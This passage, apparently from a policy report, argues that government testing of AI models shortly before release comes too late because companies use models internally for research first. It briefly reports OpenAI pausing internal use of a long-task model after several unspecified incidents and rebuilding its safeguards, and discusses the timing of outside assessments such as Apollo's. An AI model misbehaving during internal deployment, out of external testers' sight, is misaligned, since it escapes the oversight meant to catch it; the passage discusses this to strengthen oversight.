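| Planned industry body | None yet | Hoped-for launch by early 2027 |

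### Why a check at release comes too late

A company can use a model for research long before releasing it. Suppose it starts using the model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. Under a 30-day rule, the government would get access on 2 March at the earliest, 60 days after the company started using the model. If AI had made research five times as fast, the company could by then have done work that would have taken 300 days without AI, possibly including much of the work on the next model.

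Problems can also appear before a model is released. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after several incidents, and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's performance on them made it safer in real use. Testers who arrived shortly before release would have come too late to prevent those incidents, and they would never see an internal-only model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

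Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closer to what the timing problem requires, because it includes training and internal use. But even a four-month assessment could be too slow if AI greatly accelerates research. If OpenAI had a new model every 2.4 months, as in the earlier example, it would replace the model Apollo started with before the assessment ended.
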